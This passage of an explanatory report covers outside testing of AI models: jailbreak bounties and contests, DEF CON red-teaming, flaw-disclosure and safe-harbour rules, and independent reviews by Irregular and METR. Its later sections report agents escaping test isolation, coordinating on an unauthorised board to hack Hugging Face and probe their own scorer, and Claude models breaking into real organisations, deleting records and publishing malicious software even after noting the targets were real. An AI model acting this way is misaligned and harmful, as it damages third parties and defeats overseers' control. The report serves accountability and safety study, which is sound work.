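A model with a low attack success rate can still be broken, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt grows to about 63 per cent over 100 attempts, and a 0.1 per cent chance grows to about the same level over 1,000. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 39 per cent of the time.

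For the invited bounty, counting people makes more sense than counting attempts, because one person's attempts tend to be similar. If none of 183 people succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, so up to 1.6 per cent of similar people might still be able to find a universal jailbreak. In the public demonstration, one of 339 entrants found one, or about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a group of 183 would find none about 58 per cent of the time. The two contests used different filters and questions, but the bounty's result gave little reason to be surprised that someone succeeded in the demonstration.

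### Attackers learn

Neither the attempts nor the people making them are really independent. Attackers learn from their own failures and from one another, so the chance of success changes as a contest goes on. In Anthropic's demonstration, all four successes came in the last two of seven days. If each success had been equally likely on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1 per cent. Some delay was inevitable because entrants had to work through eight levels, and the prize money may have drawn in more effort. But entrants also learn by working through levels, and a formula with a constant success rate leaves this out.

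A long run of failed attacks is less reassuring because attackers learn. Three thousand variations on one bad idea reveal little more than the first few, and once somebody has a good idea, others can copy it. Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, and a single entrant had supplied every version of it. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the average attempt matters less than how long the best attacker will take to succeed and share the method.

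Copying also inflates the number of successes. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted again. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research on this problem in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

In Gray Swan's later contest, however, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, rather than accelerating as entrants learned. There were a few bursts when somebody seems to have found a method worth repeating. A steady average can also hide differences between entrants, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

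### Who enters, and what the prizes reward

Anthropic selected its bounty entrants for experience, available time and ethical judgement. They included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Gray Swan lets anyone join its contests. Neither approach is likely to attract a state weapons programme or a criminal who wants to keep a valuable jailbreak secret.

The pay may also put off some of the best people. Anthropic's $95,000 works out at about $20 for each estimated hour, and most entrants would have earned much less than the few who did well. Entrants also had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed the half-detail mark. Anthropic later added a bonus for more detailed answers and cut the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions. These changes shift effort from the partial failures that worried Willison towards the danger the company fears most.

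Gray Swan's 2025 prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first. These rules help contestants explore many scenarios quickly, but they also encourage them to reuse whatever works, which is one reason to be cautious about a total like 62,000.

Even so, a contest has an advantage over a fixed benchmark, which a developer can learn to pass. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stresses that human entrants adapt to the defences they face. A contest can also test models from developers that don't help to run it. Gray Swan's later round included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, none of which had staff among the paper's authors.

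### Who keeps the attacks

Entrants give up considerable control over their findings. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the standing version of its bounty, they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic can use or publish their data indefinitely, and it alone decides whether a finding deserves payment. An entrant who disagrees with the company about a flaw's severity cannot publish the evidence without its permission.

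Gray Swan shares its data more widely. In the later contest, each participating developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, receive all the data, so they can check the results without relying on a developer's account. Gray Swan told entrants in its 2025 contest, on the contest page *Agent Red Teaming*, that it would not train its own defences on their attacks.

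The public gets the testing software and 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. These attacks are the safest to publish, but they are little help in checking the scores for Claude or GPT.

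## Public red-teaming at DEF CON and how outsiders report flaws

DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, has hosted two large public red-teaming exercises on language models. In 2023 the organisers mostly wanted to see what a crowd could make commercial chatbots do. In 2024 they asked participants to document a flaw well enough for a developer to act on it, which was much harder.

### The 2023 event

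The AI Village, a volunteer group that runs part of DEF CON, held the first public red-teaming exercise there in August 2023 with support from the White House. Eight companies supplied models, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. About 2,200 people each got 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 tasks, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to state something false. They did not know whose model they were attacking. Participants submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and human graders awarded points.

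The event produced more than 17,000 conversations, and the organisers published a report in 2024. By then several of the companies had released newer models. The scoring also limited what anyone could learn. A participant who got a model to state a falsehood earned the same points whether the model did so every time or once in a thousand tries, so a winning conversation showed that a failure was possible but not how common it was.

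*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, raises a broader objection, that companies invite people to attack a finished system but not to help decide what to build or which harms matter. The study draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events, and asks whether the public in such exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". It calls for red-teamers to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, and to start from people's everyday experience of harm.

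That criticism is fair, but a 50-minute conference session is a poor place to influence a model's design. Singh and colleagues do value public events as education, because people learn how the models fail.

### The 2024 event

The second exercise, Generative Red Team 2, ran for two days from 9 August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the organisers' side. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. They submitted 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

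The event's rules defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. That definition works only if the developer has stated a purpose, so the organisers wrote a new model card for OLMo. They made its claims too ambitious so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether the problem in each report mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. Volunteers helped participants argue their case. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide attempts in which the model had behaved well.

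The panel sent most reports back at the first stage. Many participants had come from computer security, where one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists, and they submitted single jailbreaks. One failure proves much less about a model that behaves unpredictably. If a developer states in a model card that a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests, a single miss is consistent with the claim, but ten misses in 50 requests of the same kind would be strong evidence against it.

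The judges changed the rules during the first day to pay $50 for an interesting single failure, and kept $500 awards for evidence of a systematic one. Many jailbreaks followed, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped accepting them for the smaller prize. One security engineer was frustrated first by the rejections and then by the rule change. After several talks with the judges, he produced the systematic evidence they wanted and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards.

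OLMo's model card could be read as endorsing the model for legal advice. A participant with a background in policy research showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel changed the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues argue that this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who filed invented cases in court. This seems optimistic, because a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists is unlikely to read a model card.

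The judges also found a fault in their own set-up. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants hadn't been told about it. Testing the model and the filter separately would not have revealed the fault.

McGregor and colleagues published their account in October 2024, two months after the event, and posted the changes to the card and the judges' standard replies online. They recommend report templates, public examples of accepted reports and a way for participants to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They also advise developers to prohibit any use for which they lack the expertise to judge flaw reports. Few makers of general-purpose chatbots are likely to accept that, since it could rule out medicine, law and many other uses that customers want.

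The organisers say the event depended on talking to participants in person. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't offer in-person help to each of them, and most people who find a flaw have no panel of judges on hand to assess it.

### When nobody invited the researcher

In late 2023 a group of outside researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could be made to reveal personal information from its training data, including parts of names, phone numbers and email addresses. According to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), the researchers worked with OpenAI to make sure it had fixed the fault before they published.

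Other researchers have been treated worse. Reid Southen, an artist, investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Replacing accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen and 22 others wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the best-known proposal for protecting such work. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most details to protect the people involved.

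The companies' terms of service gave them the right to do this. In 2024 the terms for the leading systems prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards, with no general exception for research. An account ban is a serious threat to academics who need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers therefore choose tamer subjects or share findings only with friends. They base this on informal talks with colleagues who had gone ahead with safety research, and those talks are little guide to how many others were deterred altogether.

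The risk of a lawsuit is harder to judge, though for most researchers a ban seems more likely. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Security researchers have faced action under the first, but how either law applies to a jailbreak is unsettled. The closest example Longpre and colleagues give from generative AI is OpenAI's claim, in its defence against a copyright suit, that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked its model.

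### What software security does differently

Software companies and security researchers have spent about three decades developing a procedure called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker. They agree on a period, usually 90 days, for the maker to fix it, and then the researcher publishes the finding. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. The flaw also gets a public reference number, known as a CVE, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one.

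The deadline puts pressure on both sides. The researcher holds back details that would help criminals, and the maker knows it can't ignore the report forever. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that companies fix flaws much faster when outsiders disclose them.

Parts of this procedure fit AI models badly. A programmer can often fix a software flaw completely, but a developer that trains a model to resist one jailbreak may leave close variants working, so it is unclear what counts as a fix within the 90 days. Developers also change hosted models without a visible change of version, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a failure from the previous month. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour from its process for issuing CVE numbers, and asks people to report them elsewhere.

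### Where to send a report

Outsiders who find a flaw can struggle to work out where to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

Companies that did mention these flaws accepted reports of some far more often than others. Nine of the ten policies that discussed model extraction, meaning the theft of a model's inner workings, accepted reports of it. Only three of the eleven that discussed jailbreaks did so, and only one of the seven that discussed hallucinations. There are practical reasons to exclude jailbreaks, though the pattern could also suggest that companies care more about their own property than about the public. Google argued that a jailbreak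 affects only the session of the person who performs it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Paying a bounty for every jailbreak could also become very expensive, as the judges at DEF CON found within a day.

Some companies exclude jailbreaks from one reporting channel but accept them through another. Anthropic excludes them from its security programme on HackerOne and provides an email address for them instead. An earlier Anthropic programme there no longer accepts reports. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying it sometimes runs private bounties for more serious jailbreaks.

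A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several developers has to report it to each one separately. Gray Swan's contests showed that flaws often transfer between models. In their 2026 survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that forms had between 7 and 53 questions and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many people instead post their jailbreaks on social media, where developers and anyone who wants to use the jailbreaks may see them.

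### The proposed rules

In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its published rules. It would waive the terms of service that forbid such testing, and if someone else sued the researcher, it would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would restore those it had suspended by mistake.

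In return, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and report flaws promptly. If they came across private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing it would break the law.

Longpre and colleagues address the worry that criminals would call themselves researchers by making protection depend on what a person had done, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would have broken the rules and lost it.

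This addresses lawsuits well but account bans less well. A developer has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone asking about weapons, and a researcher's prompts may look just like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest either letting universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for them, or creating an open appeals process. Vetting would help academics more than an ordinary user who stumbles on a flaw. An appeal would help both, but only after the ban had interrupted their work.

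A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a broader plan by 34 authors. The plan adds a standard report form, bounties that cover safety as well as security, and a shared Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, companies that build on their models and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

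The form asks for the system, the time, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the reporter should also say how often the bad answer appears. This is the kind of evidence the DEF CON judges had struggled to get.

Longpre and Appel recommend HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence as platforms for receiving reports, and people from all three organisations helped write the plan. These contributors have useful experience, but they also have an interest in developers setting up more reporting programmes.

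### Who offers a safe harbour

In response to a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour, which had covered security research, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Under its bounty terms from that year, OpenAI protected people who followed the rules when studying problems with its models, but generally did not pay them.

Other developers offered less protection. In March 2024 Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, and both kept the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Inflection and Midjourney offered no safe harbour. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025)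 found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

Under its HackerOne policy, Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher has acted in good faith, although it says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules. That presumption offers some protection, but a researcher whose findings embarrass the company would still depend on its judgement.

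Anthropic gives uninvited researchers more freedom to publish than entrants in its paid bounty, who need its permission. Its general disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish security holes and asks them to coordinate the timing, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports.

Across the wider industry, Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18 per cent of those that did not. Many of the 264 companies had no policy, so roughly one in five overall had such a clause. These figures do not show whether the clauses cover jailbreaks.

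In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) tried to standardise legal protection for AI researchers by launching a safe harbour that its customers can adopt. Customers that do so agree not to sue researchers, to relax restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. The announcement did not name any company that had adopted it.

HackerOne's text lists conduct that may forfeit protection, such as withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competing product. The protection covers only the adopting company's own systems. If a bank builds its chatbot on another company's model, the bank can authorise tests of its own software but cannot stop the model's developer from banning the tester. No company can promise immunity from prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not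 charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all research on AI.

### One report, step by step

Longpre and several co-authors have since built a version of the reporting system, called FLARE-AI, and released it as a demonstration in July 2026. Anyone can use the website to describe a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and prepare a report for many recipients at once. Their 2026 paper includes a sample report in which a researcher recovered part of the inner workings of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the company's public interface.

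The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the sample, the answers are yes, yes and no. Because the second answer is yes, further questions cover what access an attacker would need and what they would gain. A yes to the third question would have ended the report and directed the researcher to the proper authorities.

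Next the researcher gives contact details and identifies the system. The sample mistakenly names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected model, although its description concerns ada and babbage. All three belong to OpenAI, so the report would still reach the right company, but staff might start by testing the wrong model. A standard form makes reports easier to sort, but someone still has to read them to catch errors like this.

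The researcher then rates the flaw's severity as high and its prevalence as uncommon, explains which expectations it violates and describes how to reproduce it. In the sample, the researcher also plans to disclose the flaw within 30 days instead of the customary 90. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first, yet only two of the 12 existing systems include a question about whether a flaw is already public or soon will be.

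Finally, the website turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests where to send it. The sample lists OpenAI and a general database of AI flaws. A careful researcher would probably add the CERT Coordination Center, since other developers' interfaces might have the same weakness. Its staff would review the report and contact the other companies if they thought it was warranted. They could also issue a CVE number and a public notice, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

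OpenAI would meanwhile try to reproduce the attack and change its interface. The researcher would check the fix and publish once the agreed period ended. If OpenAI did nothing, FLARE-AI could not force it to act, and the researcher's main leverage would be the threat to publish.

The FLARE-AI team developed the form with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried it on real flaws they had found earlier. The team has yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. At launch, the website could deliver reports to only a few organisations. To reach the rest, researchers still had to download the report and find out where to send it.

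## Contractors and reviewers at Anthropic: Irregular and METR

Organizations that work with a developer can see unreleased models, internal reports and records of past tests, unlike researchers who report flaws uninvited. Anthropic relied on two such organizations in 2026. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, built mock computer networks for Claude models to attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), read Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk and judged whether the evidence supported it.

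Irregular's tests led to break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic discovered them only after OpenAI had disclosed an accident of its own.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The models had then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

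In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe a hack lasting several days that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents had been trying to find out how the software that scored their test worked.

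### How Claude got into three organisations

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its own tests. It searched the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Irregular had built the exercises involved in all six.

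Each exercise was a game of capture the flag. The tester hid secret information on a machine in a mock network, gave the model a fictional scenario, and told it to break in and retrieve the secret. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's database without permission. These were capability evaluations, meant to measure what Claude could do rather than to attack its safeguards. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, but left their safety training in place.

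Anthropic's prompt told Claude that its environment was simulated and that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but argues that some tests need a controlled connection because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

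The most damaging incident began when Irregular invented a company for its scenario without realising that a real website used the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the mock company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

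Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, describing this in its reasoning as part of the exercise. The software stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new software for threats, and Claude used login details from that system to get into the company's database. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding the target was real.

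Irregular points out that the website in the first incident lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about how much skill Claude showed, but it does not make the break-in less serious for the website's owners.

### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and disclosed them publicly on 30 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it could not reach one of the three organisations at first. The other two had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed them before the review either, although the earliest dated from April.

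The six runs were about one in every 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. According to Irregular, the trouble usually started hundreds of steps into a run, and monitoring software struggles with such tests because a model that is supposed to be hacking looks suspicious throughout. The firm also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. These difficulties help explain why nobody came across the incidents by chance, but not why nobody checked whether the machines were online.

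Anthropic's own search also missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set of tests with internet access that the first search had overlooked. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic found before METR's formal investigation began and disclosed on 9 September.

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) relays the company's account of the incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. Eventually it found a third party's machine, took control of it and read one person's personal information. A working quit command would probably have prevented this.

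Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. It found no others "of similar or worse severity", though that wording doesn't rule out milder ones.

### A change of explanation

In July Anthropic listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. It had found its own incidents through a proactive review. Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw. The cause of Anthropic's incidents was closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in how the model tends to act). Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

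The first two differences still hold, although the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. Anthropic abandoned the third in September, and its experiments weakened the fourth. When researchers reran parts of the newest model's session, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The July explanation relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, which kept describing the internet as a simulation. To test whether that reasoning was trustworthy, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its session one piece at a time, without the context. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1 per cent of its steps.

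Researchers also restarted the session at two earlier points and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention that possibility, but its behaviour barely changed. It gave up its original route to the registry only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22 per cent of the reruns.

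Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. The accident that revealed it gave the models real targets and a plausible reason to think that nothing was real, a combination Anthropic had never tested.

The company has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, the test does not show what they would do on the real internet.

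The two companies' incidents still differ in an important way. OpenAI's models broke out of a test that was supposed to be isolated, and hundreds of agents worked together. Each copy of Claude worked alone and met no barrier, so properly isolating the tests would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

### Promised changes

In July Anthropic promised to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its vendors more rigorously. By September it had set requirements for partners before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and had added pre-release tests, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag game with no permitted solution. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine the evidence for the incident that worried it most.

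Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers, read more transcripts by hand, and recheck invented company names before every run. Rechecking names should have been routine, because someone can register a matching web address at any time after the first check. Irregular also plans a white paper on safe practice, including standards for internet access.

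These disclosures depended on developers searching their own records and choosing to publish. But in early September an outside group, Nightingale Collective, reported finding about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Muncaster, the agents used the site to share answers during a research task. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said that AI developers still had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

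### METR investigates the incidents

When Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, it announced that METR would independently investigate all four. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic has permitted to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

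These terms are generous compared with those of the investigation at OpenAI, which, according to noze, lasted six days on site. Access to employees could be especially useful, because transcripts can mislead. At OpenAI, noze reports, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

METR published its findings about OpenAI about five weeks after the company's disclosure, and METR's president discussed them at a U.S. Senate hearing on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November, but by early December METR did not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's incidents. For now, the fullest explanation of Claude's behaviour is Anthropic's own, and the company has already changed it once.

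### Reviewing an argument

METR also reviews the documents in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. Constantin noted that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

The company supports that rating with a chain of numbered claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across all its behaviour. It adds that monitoring and other measures would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

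A red-teamer needs only one reproducible failure, but someone reviewing an argument has to decide whether each claim is supported well enough and whether the claims together justify the conclusion. A reviewer can therefore agree with the conclusion and still find the argument poor, which is roughly what Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

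Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The reason for a low risk rating affects how long it stays valid, and a rating that depends on limited capability needs to be reassessed for every stronger model. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1 per cent chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and safeguards would fail to stop it half the time. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1 per cent. If the next model is more capable and the 1 per cent becomes 20 per cent, the risk rises to 2 per cent,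 even though alignment and safeguards are no worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they were checking Anthropic's evidence as Anthropic had presented it. Examples that appeared in the internal version but not the public one led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

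Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends withholding information from the public on the grounds that some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company prefers to show it to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. This is reasonable for details of monitoring, which could help someone evade it, but the public has to take the evaluators' word for what the details show.

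### More access, more redactions

METR saw much more material for two documents it published on 5 November about the risk that AI will speed up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

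METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors' work. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, report that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

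That table helps readers see where the gaps are, but they still cannot judge whether METR read the missing evidence correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The lightweight October review, by contrast, was published with no redactions. Deeper access gives a reviewer better evidence, but the company is likely to want more of that evidence kept secret.

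METR's reviews have had some effect on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix explaining the differences. This is good evidence that a reviewer can get a developer to improve its argument, but weaker evidence that a review can stop a release. The October and November reviews appeared more than three months after the period they covered, too late to influence most decisions about those models.

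### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Irregular sells tests to AI developers and could lose other customers if it publicly embarrassed one. Anthropic says that outside partners provide independent assessments, and Irregular does bring its own staff, methods and test environments, but the commercial risk may affect what it tells the public. Irregular waited to publish its account of the incidents until all the relevant customers had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes", and named none of them.

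Irregular's account is also less informative than Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which fits the incident with the company name, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its incidents. Irregular also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems, but its customers are AI developers, and the models attacked other organisations. Neither company's account gives the terms of their contract, so it is unclear what Irregular could have published if it had disagreed with Anthropic.

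METR is in a stronger position. According to noze, it did the OpenAI investigation without payment. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's control over publication has varied. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of the misalignment section or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic did neither, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. In an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies had no power to approve the industry-wide report.

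On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

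Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed the arrangement in September and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

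The ties are a conflict of interest, though METR's criticisms in May and October are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The new terms Anthropic announced in October, a month after the essay, remove the veto but don't give METR any power over a release.

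Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Another evaluator would need the same confidential evidence to repeat METR's November assessment, and might interpret the ambiguous parts differently. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

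## Government institutes that test models before release

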